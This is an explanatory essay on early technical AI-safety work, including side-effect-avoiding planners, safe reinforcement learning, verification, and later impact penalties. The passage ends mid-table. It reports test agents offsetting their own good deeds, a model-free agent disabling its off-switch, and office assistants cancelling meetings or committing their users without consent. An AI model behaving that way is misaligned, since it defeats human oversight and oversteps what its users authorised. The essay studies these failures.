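# Engineering work on safe AI before 2010 and its absence from histories of alignment

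## What this engineering work was, and the ideas needed to follow it

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial agents do what people want without causing harm. An agent here is a program or machine that chooses actions to reach a goal. Between the mid-1980s and the end of the 2000s, before the field had settled on its present name, researchers in planning, reinforcement learning, formal verification and control engineering developed methods for keeping agents from doing damage. They published this work in the journals and conference proceedings of their own disciplines.

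Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, described two scenarios in which an agent does damage while carrying out an order. In one, a construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In the other, someone tells a softbot, a software agent that acts on a computer by issuing commands, to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and it does so by deleting irreplaceable documents without first copying them to tape. Weld and Etzioni concluded that some ways of carrying out an order are worse than others, and that sometimes an agent should not carry it out at all. Their title refers to the rule in Isaac Asimov's fiction that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

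Alignment researchers now call the steamroller and the lost files side effects, meaning changes an agent makes to the world that were not part of its goal. The puzzle is that a technical literature on side effects, and on the dangers of machines that learn, had been in print for years before the date many histories of the field give for the start of technical work. These histories go from the early warnings of Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge to the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, and place that start with Yudkowsky and Bostrom or later.

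A paper counts as technical here if it contains a method that somebody else could implement, a proof about what a system will do, or a test with a result. Warnings that machines may escape human control don't count, however early they came, and neither do Asimov's stories or philosophical arguments about what machines ought to value. Weld and Etzioni called their paper a "call to arms", but it counts because it also gives formal definitions of two kinds of harm, an algorithm for avoiding them, and an analysis of how much computation the algorithm needs.

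### Where the work came from

The oldest strand is system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in aircraft, weapons and industrial plants. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, surveyed its application to software in 1986. Her *Software Safety* (Leveson, 1987) set out a curriculum module on the subject for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University.

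Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, produced the largest group of papers. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), Singh, Barto and colleagues asked how a robot could practise without hitting the walls. Heger proposed in 1994 that an agent should choose actions by their worst possible outcome rather than their average one. Neuneier and Mihatsch published a learning algorithm in 1999 with a single parameter that sets how much the agent avoids or seeks risk. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011), Geibel and Wysotzki instead defined risk as the probability of ever entering a dangerous state.

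*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) applies formal verification to agents that change their own plans. Gordon, who worked at the Naval Research Laboratory in Washington, quoted Weld and Etzioni's call to arms and set out to answer it for such agents. *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Perkins and Barto, 2002) applies proof techniques from control engineering to learning agents. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), which came from research on multi-agent systems, reports on Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California ran in daily use for more than six months. The year 2011 on three of these papers is the date of their online copies, and the table gives the year in which each work first appeared.

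| Year | Work | Community | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Leveson's survey | System safety | Software in control of dangerous processes |
| 1987 | Leveson | System safety | Teaching module on the same subject |
| 1993 | Singh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Fewer failures during exploration |
| 1994 | Weld and Etzioni | Planning | Plans that avoid or undo harm |
| 1994 | Heger | Reinforcement learning | Choice by worst outcome |
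| 1999 | Neuneier and Mihatsch | Reinforcement learning | Adjustable aversion to risk |
| 2000 | Gordon | Formal methods, multi-agent systems | Fresh checks after an agent has learned |
| 2002 | *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* | Multi-agent systems | When an assistant should hand a decision to a person |
| 2002 | Perkins and Barto | Reinforcement learning, control engineering | Guarantees that hold during learning |
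| 2005 | Geibel and Wysotzki | Reinforcement learning | A ceiling on the probability of disaster |

In the first sentence of their 2002 paper, Perkins and Barto listed Singh, Weld and Etzioni, Neuneier and Mihatsch, and Gordon together as evidence that AI practitioners were paying more attention to safety and reliability. They could already see a line of research spanning three of the communities in the table.

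### Planning and learning

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the present state to a goal. Suppose the goal is to print a file that is stored on disk in compressed form. The print command works only on uncompressed files, so the planner looks for an action that uncompresses the file, finds the uncompress command, and returns a plan to uncompress the file and then print it. This plan meets the goal but leaves the file taking up more disk space, which the search does not take into account. The planner will add a step to compress the file again only if someone specifies that its original state should be restored.

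Classical planning, the form of planning that Weld and Etzioni used, makes the strong assumptions that the agent knows the initial state completely and correctly, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has an exactly predictable result.

Reinforcement learning drops the last of these. Its usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the state, picks an action, receives a reward, and finds itself in a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and action, not on the path that led there. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Geibel and Wysotzki give the standard measure of success, the return:

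$$R = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The value of a policy in a given state is the average return it earns starting from that state, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest value.

A chemical plant with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. At each step the agent chooses low heat, which earns 1 and carries no danger, or high heat, which earns 2 but has a one-in-ten chance of an explosion that ends production for good. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing low heat has the value $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. Always choosing high heat has the value $V$ that solves $V = 2 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times V$, which is about 10.5. High heat therefore scores better, even though it makes an eventual explosion certain. The mathematics is correct, but the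 reward counts an explosion only as lost output.

A second danger comes from learning itself. An agent that does not know the transition probabilities must try actions to find out what they do, which is called exploration. In the plant, an agent that learns only by experience would have to cause an explosion to learn that high heat is dangerous. In a milder case, simulated by Singh and colleagues, a robot that learned to cross two rooms by trying out raw accelerations hit the walls more than 200 times. Collisions in a simulator do no damage, but Singh and colleagues were thinking of expensive hardware. They noted that earlier research on reinforcement learning had not dealt with how to guarantee a minimum level of performance while the agent learns.

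### Checking and controlling

Formal verification uses proof rather than testing to check that a system behaves as specified. Model checking, the kind most relevant here, starts with a finite model of the system, which consists of a list of states and the rules for moving between them. A program then searches all the states the system can reach to determine whether a stated property holds. If it doesn't, the program produces a counterexample, which is a particular run of the system that violates the property.

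Gordon illustrated this with a planetary mission. A rover far from the lander is either collecting samples or delivering them. A second rover, which shuttles between the first and the lander, is either receiving or delivering. The lander is transmitting to Earth, pausing, or receiving. Together the three have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states, and one might require that the second rover never be delivering while the lander is transmitting. A person could check twelve states by hand, but the number multiplies with every added agent. Ten agents with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and real systems have far more. By 1994 researchers had checked a system with $10^{120}$ states with techniques that shrink the search. Gordon pointed out, however, that many of these applied only in restricted cases and few ran without human help.

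The method had already proved useful in ordinary engineering. Gordon cites a system for making buildings more resistant to earthquakes, in which a model checker found an error that would have made the vibrations worse.

Control engineers work mostly with quantities that vary continuously, such as temperature, speed or the angle of a wing, so there is no finite list of states to search. Their basic device is feedback. A controller measures a quantity, compares it with the desired value and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. The engineer needs to know that the temperature will settle near the chosen value and not swing ever more widely around it. Perkins and Barto observe that control problems commonly require only that a system be kept within a range or brought back to an operating point, not that this be done in the best possible way. A reinforcement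 learner, by contrast, tries to maximise a quantity, with no guaranteed minimum level of performance.

The classic tool for proving that a system settles is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls steadily as the system runs. A ball rolling on a level floor loses energy to friction, so we know it must come to rest, even if we don't know where or when. For the thermostat, the function can be the difference between the room's temperature and 20 degrees, with anything within one degree counted as settled. If the room starts at 26 degrees and the difference shrinks by at least half a degree every minute until the room has settled, then it settles within twelve minutes. We can prove this without predicting the exact temperature at any moment.

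The proof holds only if the function's value really does fall steadily. Engineers derive that fall from a mathematical model of the room, so if the model assumes the windows are closed and one is open, the proof does not apply to the real room. Perkins and Barto raise this worry about control theory in general, and they also concede that finding a suitable function for a given problem may be hard.

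### Verification and validity

The open window is one example of a wider limit on proof. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) distinguishes verification from validity. Verification concerns whether a system meets its specification ("Did I build the system right?"). Validity concerns whether a system that meets its specification behaves as people want ("Did I build the right system?"). Software engineers had long made the same distinction, usually using the word "validation" for the second question.

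In their account, a theorem about an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the agent's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can be true and still fail to protect anyone, because φ may be false. For example, suppose a softbot deletes only files that have a copy on tape, and its planner assumes that nothing but the softbot changes the world. If a colleague reuses the tape while the plan is running, the softbot still deletes the file, and no copy remains.

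The other way to fail is for ψ to be the wrong requirement. Russell and his co-authors use a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and is able to empty its own container. It will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. Weld and Etzioni's scenarios show the same kind of failure. The pothole was filled and the disk was less than 90 per cent full, so a verifier with only the order as its specification would have passed both machines.

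Proof does not solve this problem. Russell and colleagues point out that nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check a specification against, and that in ordinary software a correct specification can be harder to write than correct code. Several methods in the table leave the specification to a person. Weld and Etzioni's user writes down which conditions the agent must not disturb, Gordon's user supplies the properties to check, and Geibel and Wysotzki start from states that someone has already marked as dangerous. The guarantees can therefore be strong, but they cover only the harms that someone thought to list.

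### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson approached the problem by way of accidents. Her 1986 survey, *Software Safety: Why, What, and How*, treats safety as a property of the whole system rather than of any one component. A program can physically harm people only through the machinery it controls and the people around that machinery, so calling a program safe means very little without saying what it controls. Safety also differs from reliability, since the delete command in the softbot scenario did harm even though it worked exactly as its manual said it would.

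The standard case in this literature is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) count six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, some of which caused death or serious injury. The Therac-25 was not an AI system and chose no goals, but it belongs to this history because its accidents had documented the danger of trusting software to control physical machinery before softbots existed.

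Gordon gives an example closer to autonomous agents. In New York in 1991, the local electric utilities faced more demand than they could meet, and the telephone company AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. This caused a local overload that cut AT&T's own power and took down its regional network. The failure spread to communications across the country, and air travel stopped nationwide. People had made the adjustment by hand, and it was reasonable from their point of view. Gordon expected software agents to take over such decisions, so she wanted to check the agents' joint plan as well as each agent's own.

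Near the end of their paper, Weld and Etzioni cited Leveson's survey and asked how the safety of agents relates to the safety of software in general. They left the question open, and their algorithm deals with a single agent in a world where nothing else causes change.

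## A planner that refuses to cause harm

Weld and Etzioni had a real program in mind when they wrote about a softbot that deletes files. Etzioni had started the Internet Softbot project at the University of Washington in 1991, and *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) described what the program could do by then. It typed commands into a Unix shell and could send mail, fetch files from other machines, rearrange files on its own machine, and query directories of people on the internet. The user said only what she wanted. If she asked it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it looked up every Mitchell there, asked her to choose if it found several, and then planned the delivery.

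Etzioni and Weld saw the greatest danger in this freedom to choose the means. A planner is sound if every plan it returns achieves the goal. But plans that achieve the same goal can have different side effects, so a sound planner may still pick one that destroys a year's work. They wanted the softbot to be safe (refusing to make destructive changes), tidy (putting things back as it found them), thrifty (limiting its use of valuable resources) and vigilant (blocking human actions that have unintended consequences). *The First Law of Robotics*, which appeared at that year's conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, formally defines safety and tidiness and gives a planning algorithm for both.

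### Why constraints and not scores

Weld and Etzioni asked how to define harm formally, how an agent can avoid it without excessive computation, what the agent should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself. They worked out answers to the first three questions and sketched an answer to the fourth.

Decision theory already answered the first question with the utility function, which ranks the possible states of the world and so lets an agent tell a bad outcome from a worse one. Weld and Etzioni granted that a utility function can express more than their own method can, but objected to the computation it requires. An ordinary planner stops at the first plan that reaches the goal, while a planner with a utility function has to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining all of them. With ten possible actions at each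 of six steps, there are a million plans.

Weld and Etzioni also considered temporal logic, a language for stating what must hold at which times. Designers could require the agent to prove, before every action, that the action does no harm, but Weld and Etzioni called this elegant but intractable. They found the existing planners that accepted goals about time too slow. They also considered reactive agents, which respond directly to their surroundings without planning, but engineers would have to make such an agent safe separately for each goal, and again for each user with a different idea of harm.

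As a compromise, the planner uses constraints and accepts any plan that reaches the goal without breaking one. A constraint can forbid the loss of a file, but it cannot express that losing a thesis is worse than losing a shopping list.

For simple constraints, their objection about the computation required is weaker now than it was in 1994. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, studied planning with a formula that must stay false throughout the plan, which is simpler than a full temporal constraint. Their planner learns during the search which states lead unavoidably to the forbidden condition. In a large experiment, their techniques often did better than both translating the constraint into an ordinary planning problem and simply discarding the forbidden states.

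### Forbidding only new damage

A dont-disturb constraint contains a logical sentence, and no action of the agent may make that sentence false where it was true at the start. Weld and Etzioni's main example protects files that have no back-up:

$$\text{dont-disturb}(\text{written.to.tape}(f) \lor \text{isa}(f, \text{file}))$$

The bracketed sentence means that $f$ is on tape or is still a file on the disk. The variable $f$ stands for anything, so the constraint covers every file without naming any. Three invented cases show how it works.

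| File | On disk at the start | On tape at the start | Sentence at the start | May the agent delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paper.tex | Yes | No | True | Only after copying it to tape |
| mail-1993 | Yes | Yes | True | Yes, because the copy keeps the sentence true |
| lost-draft | No | No | False | Nothing is left to protect |

For the formal definition, let $W_0$ be the description of the world at the start and $W_j$ the description after the agent's $j$-th action. Let $C$ be the sentence, and let $\theta$ be a substitution that replaces its variables with particular things, such as $f$ with paper.tex. The symbol $\models$ means "implies". A sequence of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if

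$$\text{for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n \text{ and every } \theta:\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta.$$

Planners of this kind often leave the order of some steps open. A plan therefore counts as safe only if every order it allows passes the test.

The definition always refers back to $W_0$, so the agent has no duty to repair damage that existed before it started. Weld and Etzioni imagine a constraint that protects all of a user's files from being read by others. If a file is already readable by others when the agent gets its order, the agent may leave it that way, but it may not make any other file readable.

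This restriction prevents conflicts that can arise between stronger rules. If one rule requires that a condition be kept true and another that it be kept false, no agent can obey both. No algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such rules contains a conflict, because that would require deciding whether a set of first-order sentences can be true together. Weld and Etzioni state that any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent. They print no proof, but there is a short one. If the agent does nothing, nothing changes, because they also assume that nobody else changes anything. Every sentence that was true at the start stays true, so doing nothing satisfies any set of these constraints.

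They illustrate the point with an extreme case, dont-disturb($P(x) \land \neg P(x)$), which they read as an order never to change whether $P$ holds of anything. The formal definition does not quite give this result. It protects only what is true at the start, and "$P$ and not $P$" is never true, so the constraint protects nothing when treated as a single sentence. Applying the definition to each half separately does give their reading. The constraint is consistent either way, but the slip matters in practice because a user may make a similar mistake and write a constraint that protects less than she thinks.

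Consistency doesn't make the agent useful, either. A user can keep adding constraints without ever creating a contradiction, but the agent may then refuse most of her orders.

### Testing each action before it enters the plan

The planner builds its plan backwards from the goal, one action at a time. Planners of the time already checked whether a new action would undo something that another step relied on. Weld and Etzioni extended this check, called threat detection, to cover harm.

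Before adding an action, the planner uses a function called violation to compare each of the action's effects with each constraint. The function returns "false" if the effect cannot break the constraint and "true" if it necessarily does. Otherwise it returns the condition under which harm would occur. For example, if the effect is $\neg P$ and the constraint protects $P \lor Q$, the function returns $\neg Q$, because losing $P$ does harm only when $Q$ is false.

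When the result is anything other than "false", the planner has four possible repairs:

1. It can disavow the effect if the effect was already true at the start. Making a file readable does no new damage if the file was readable before.
2. It can confront an effect that occurs only under some condition. The Unix command for moving a file, for instance, destroys another file only if one with the same name is already at the destination. The planner may use the command once it has made sure that there is no such file.
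3. It can evade the harm by arranging that the condition returned by the function will not hold after the action.
4. It can refuse to add the action, and go back to look for another way to reach the subgoal.

In the disk-space example, the planner considers deleting paper.tex, which has no copy on tape. The effect of the deletion is that paper.tex is no longer a file, and the violation function returns the condition "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner can't disavow the effect, because paper.tex was a file at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because the delete command always deletes. It can evade the harm by adding the subgoal that paper.tex be on tape, which the archive command achieves. The finished plan copies the file to tape and then deletes it.

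If the machine has no tape drive, the planner rejects this deletion and looks for another way to free space, perhaps by deleting a file that has a copy. If there is no safe way, the agent refuses the order. Weld and Etzioni intended a dont-disturb constraint to override a direct order, as the First Law overrides the Second in Asimov's stories.

The check itself takes little computation. Each call to the violation function takes $O(ec)$ time, so the time grows at most in proportion to $e \times c$, where $e is the number of facts the action changes and $c$ is the number of basic statements in the constraint once it is in a standard form. Deleting paper.tex changes one fact and the constraint has two basic statements, so two comparisons are enough. An action that changes five facts, checked against twenty constraints of three statements each, needs $5 \times 3 \times 20 = 300$ comparisons,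 and doubling the number of constraints doubles that to 600.

Total planning time is harder to predict, as Weld and Etzioni acknowledged. Refusals leave fewer options at each step, which can speed up the search, but they can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever. If an action still has blanks in it, such as "delete some file", the function may return too broad a condition. The planner may then miss a harmless plan, though it still never accepts a harmful one. Weld and Etzioni believed fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case.

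### Putting things back

Some conditions are worth keeping without being worth a refusal. Printing a compressed file means uncompressing it, for example, and a dont-disturb constraint on compression would forbid that. The weaker constraint restore(compressed($f$)) requires only that the file be compressed again at the end. With $G$ for the user's goal and $W_n$ for the world after the last action, the definition is

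$$\text{for every } \theta:\quad \text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } \left( W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta \right).$$

The last part releases the agent from the constraint when the goal contradicts it. If the user orders the agent to uncompress a file, the agent does not recompress it afterwards. The order of priority is therefore dont-disturb, then the goal, then restore.

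Weld and Etzioni also wanted the agent to carry out an order when the only way to do so leaves a mess. Their formula does not cover this case, because an order to print a file does not imply that the file should stay uncompressed, but their algorithm handles it by planning in two phases. In the first phase, the planner looks for a safe plan that reaches the goal, ignoring tidiness. In the second, it runs the violation function on the effects of the plan's actions, this time with the restore constraints. Wherever an action has spoiled something that was in order at the start, the planner adds a clean-up goal and tries to extend the plan to meet it. If it cannot meet a clean-up goal, it drops that goal and moves on to the next.

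Cleaning can cause new mess, so the planner checks the clean-up actions too. Wiping a kitchen counter, for example, may drop crumbs on a clean floor. The planner can then add a step to sweep the floor or to catch the crumbs as they fall.

The method can fail because the planner ignores tidiness in the first phase. Suppose the agent can print a file by converting either the original or a copy, and no command reverses the conversion. If the planner chooses to convert the original in the first phase, it cannot restore the file in the second, even though a tidy plan existed. The planner could go back and revise the first phase whenever this happens, but Weld and Etzioni feared that it would end up searching through every way of reaching the goal.

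Weld and Etzioni expected such failures to be rare, because most software commands have an opposite and people have arranged kitchens and computers so that they are easy to tidy. They also conjectured that an agent can usually meet its clean-up goals one after another, in any order, without undoing earlier ones. If so, the extra work grows only in proportion to the length of the original plan. They reported that the failure had not come up in the cases they had investigated, but these almost certainly were not runs of the softbot with the constraints in place, since in July 1994 they described the safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". They supported the method with definitions, worked examples and an analysis of cost, but no experiments.

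### What the method took for granted

The assumption of complete information did not suit the softbot, which was designed to work with incomplete information. It had information about only a small part of the internet, so a record of only one Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon did not establish that there were no others. It had to run a command to find out. The assumption that nobody else changes anything did not suit it either, since it worked on a network full of other users. Weld and Etzioni put these two assumptions at the top of their list of open problems. David Pynadath and Milind Tambe later worked on uncertainty, and Gordon on agents that learn.

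Someone has to choose predicates such as "written to tape" for the constraints and also describe each action by listing every fact it changes. Weld and Etzioni excluded general rules that would let the planner infer further effects. If the description of a command that removes a folder omits the deletion of the files inside, the violation function will report no violation.

Resources raise a different problem, because using some of them is often legitimate. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and Weld and Etzioni asked how many. They suggested a further constraint, min-consume, for valuable resources, but an agent might have to examine every possible plan to find the one that uses the least. They had rejected utility functions for the same reason.

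For the fourth question, about people who harm themselves, they proposed adding an argument that names whose actions a constraint covers. With "self", it would cover only the agent's own actions. With "Sam", the agent would also clean up after Sam and try to stop him from doing damage, and with "everyone", it would do the same for all people. They also saw problems with this proposal. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it may tidy away things they are still using. They expected users to find such an agent extremely annoying. In a world it cannot fully observe, the agent might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

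### Later measures of side effects

Research on side effects in the alignment field started from a more extreme worry. In *The Mathematics of Reduced Impact*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2012) asked how to keep a superintelligent AI from transforming the world in pursuit of a small goal, such as making a thousand paper clips. Because nobody could list in advance everything such an AI must leave alone, Armstrong wanted a single number for its total impact, which designers could subtract from its score.

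To measure an AI's impact, one needs something to compare the world with, which later researchers call a baseline. Armstrong's baseline was a world without the AI. He imagined sending the AI's code down a wire on which a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The impact is the difference between the future predicted if the code arrives and the one predicted if it does not. A direct comparison fails because every detailed future either contains the AI or doesn't, so no future is likely in both cases. Armstrong therefore suggested grouping futures by a huge number of rough measurements, from national income to the volume of sewage. One reader objected that an AI penalized for its impact would need enormous power to cancel every effect of its own existence. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) developed the approach at greater length.

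*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought the problem to ordinary machine learning with the example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room contains too many other breakable things to penalise each one. Amodei and colleagues also explained that a designer cannot simply penalise the distance between the present state and the starting state, because the agent would then resist every change, including those made by nature or other people.

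*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this and other choices in small simulated grid worlds. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus $\beta \cdot d(s; s')$, where $s$ is the resulting state, $s'$ is the baseline, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal nearby. When the baseline was the starting state, both of the more refined measures of distance led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi could not be undone. That agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In another world, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Krakovna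 and colleagues set the baseline to the world in which the agent had never acted, where the vase breaks. With several versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break, a behaviour they call offsetting.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a baseline that avoids both faults, and Krakovna and colleagues later adopted a version of it. It compares the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. Changes made by others appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. The agent is also penalized only once for rescuing the vase, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

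The measure of distance matters as well. A simple measure asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state, and it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which averages the loss over all the states $x$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible states:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\left( R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0 \right)$$

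$R(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box to the right leaves eight of them reachable, the penalty is 0.2, and if pushing it into a corner leaves three, the penalty is 0.7. In a test of this kind, agents with the simple measure pushed the box into the corner under every baseline and scored 0. Agents with relative reachability came close to the best possible score.

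Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and penalises any action that changes how well it could do on them:

$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \left| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \right|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the return the agent could get on the $i$-th extra reward by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then maximizing that reward, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The extra rewards can be random, and in one test five random ones were enough to prevent the side effect. Damage that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make many others harder too, so the agent can avoid it without knowing which goal people care about.

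The penalty also counts gains in ability, for a reason absent from the 1994 paper. An agent that disables its own off-switch keeps its ability to pursue every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not apply. With the full method, the agent left the switch alone and got the best outcome in all five of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds. The original form of relative reachability failed in two of them. Turner and colleagues attributed the difference to the baseline and the counting of gains, and expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used the same baseline and also counted gains.

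| Method | Compared with | What counts as harm | Can the task override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dont-disturb | The world at the start | A listed condition becomes false after any action | No |
| restore | The world at the start | A listed condition is false at the end | Yes, if the goal requires it |
| Reduced impact | A world without the AI | A different predicted future | Yes, if the reward is large enough |
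| Relative reachability, stepwise version | Doing nothing at this step | Fewer states within reach | Yes, if the reward is large enough |
| Attainable utility preservation | Doing nothing at this step | A change in how well the agent could do on other goals | Yes, if the reward is large enough |

The main advance of the later measures is that nobody has to list what the agent must leave alone. They also handle degrees of harm, which Weld and Etzioni had left open. Krakovna and colleagues use the omelette too, and in their version the reward for making it outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. *The First Law of Robotics* had also partly anticipated the problem with baselines. Weld and Etzioni took the starting state as their reference point but said that the agent need not clean up after others. Their formula for restore would fail in the sushi restaurant because it requires the dish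 to be back at the end no matter who ate it, but their algorithm would avoid this problem because it creates clean-up goals only for effects of the agent's own actions.

Penalties replaced the planner's refusal to cause harm. A large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase, so the designer has to find a penalty weight that prevents this. Krakovna and colleagues accepted this drawback because a strict constraint against irreversible change would forbid breaking eggs for an omelette, however large the reward. They agreed that constraints work well where people know exactly what the agent must avoid.

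Work on the new measures repeated some of the assumptions made in 1994. The agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if they did nothing, and assumed that each action has only one possible result when estimating reachability. The version of attainable utility preservation that passed all five tests also had a perfect model, but a version that learned without a model disabled the off-switch.

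The amount of computation was again a problem. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is feasible on a small grid, but a planning problem with a hundred true-or-false facts has $2^{100}$ states. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for staying able to carry out possible later tasks, without giving it a reason to interfere with changes made by others. It leaves more complex environments, and interference when outcomes depend on chance, to later work.

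### The same order on a shared server

An imagined case shows where the 1994 method would fail outside its assumptions. A company lets an agent run commands on a server that forty people share, gives it Weld and Etzioni's constraint about tape, and orders it to free disk space.

Suppose the back-up records list a tape as holding last year's accounts, but the tape is blank. This breaks the assumption that the agent has correct information, and the agent deletes the accounts without finding any violation.

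Suppose a colleague saves a new report after the agent has started. The report was neither on disk nor on tape in $W_0$, so the constraint does not protect it. If the planner considers deleting it, the effect "this is not a file" was already true in $W_0$, so the planner disavows it. Checking against the state just before each action, as the later baselines effectively do, would protect the report. It would also protect every temporary file the agent makes, so the agent would have to copy each one to tape before deleting it.

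If the server holds a database in one large file, the agent can empty the database and leave the file in place, and the sentence about files stays true. Attainable utility preservation might penalize this, since an empty database makes many other goals harder to reach. But to compute the penalty, the agent would need to predict what the server and its forty users would do if the agent did nothing.

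The hardest case for the 1994 method is an agent that writes and runs its own scripts. The violation function requires a list of an action's effects before the action runs, and nobody has written one for a script the agent has just created. A designer could have the planner assume that an unknown script may change anything, but then it would refuse to run almost every script.

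## Harm rules in office assistants and medical advisers

Weld and Etzioni assumed that an agent has complete information and that nobody else changes its world, but neither assumption holds in an office. Electric Elves, a system of assistants at the University of Southern California, gave each member of a research group an agent called Friday. These agents rescheduled meetings, found speakers for the group's research talks, tracked where people were and arranged lunch (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2001, *Electric Elves*).

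A Friday could do harm without destroying anything. If it wrongly announced that its user would miss a meeting, the others might go ahead without her. If it announced nothing, they might wait for her. She usually knew whether she was coming, but she might be away from her desk and slow to answer. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Paul Scerri, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe studied how an agent should choose between acting and asking. An agent with adjustable autonomy varies how much it decides for itself and hands some decisions to a person.

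### The version that learned when to ask

The first Fridays learned from their users, as a successful earlier meeting scheduler had. Whenever a decision came up, the agent recorded a dozen or so facts about the situation and asked the user what she wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program used her answers to build two decision trees, which classify a case by a series of tests. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether to ask her first.

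Early tests were promising. But an agent that had learned to ask would then wait indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees wasted their time in the meeting room. The developers added a limit of five minutes, after which the agent acted on its own. When they ran this version around the clock, it failed in ways that Scerri and colleagues called dramatic:

- Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
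- Pynadath's agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit forced it to choose.
- One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give.

The agent that kept postponing was correctly applying a rule it had learned. Each delay was short, but together they came to about four hours, and the rule left out the nuisance to everyone else. The time limit had a different fault. It applied only to decisions the agent had learned to leave to its user, and it gave those decisions back to the agent.

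### Putting a price on delay and error

The developers replaced the trees with a method that plans a whole sequence of steps in advance. For example, the agent can ask the user, postpone the meeting if she doesn't reply, ask again, and finally decide by itself. Scerri and colleagues call such a sequence a transfer-of-control strategy. Without a postponement, its expected utility is

$$EU = \int_0^\infty P(t)\,\bigl[\,Q(t) - W(t)\,\bigr]\,dt$$

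Here $P(t)$ is the probability density that the person or agent in charge makes the decision at time $t$, $Q(t)$ is the expected quality of that decision, and $W(t)$ is the loss from keeping the team waiting until then. Postponing the meeting incurs a fixed penalty but reduces the later loss from waiting.

The agent should take control back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the user's decision over its own. Suppose that each minute of waiting loses 1 unit of value, and that the user takes five minutes to reply on average and is equally likely to reply in any minute, however long she has been silent. The expected loss from further waiting is then always 5. If her decision is worth 8 more than the agent's, the agent should keep waiting, even after an hour. In a meeting room, though, each extra minute of delay is worse than the last. Scerri and colleagues therefore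 let the loss rise exponentially, which in most cases makes it best for the agent to decide eventually.

They estimated that users took five minutes on average to answer a message at their workstation and an hour to answer one on a handheld computer. With these and other estimates, they calculated the expected utility of four strategies:

| Meeting and user's location | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
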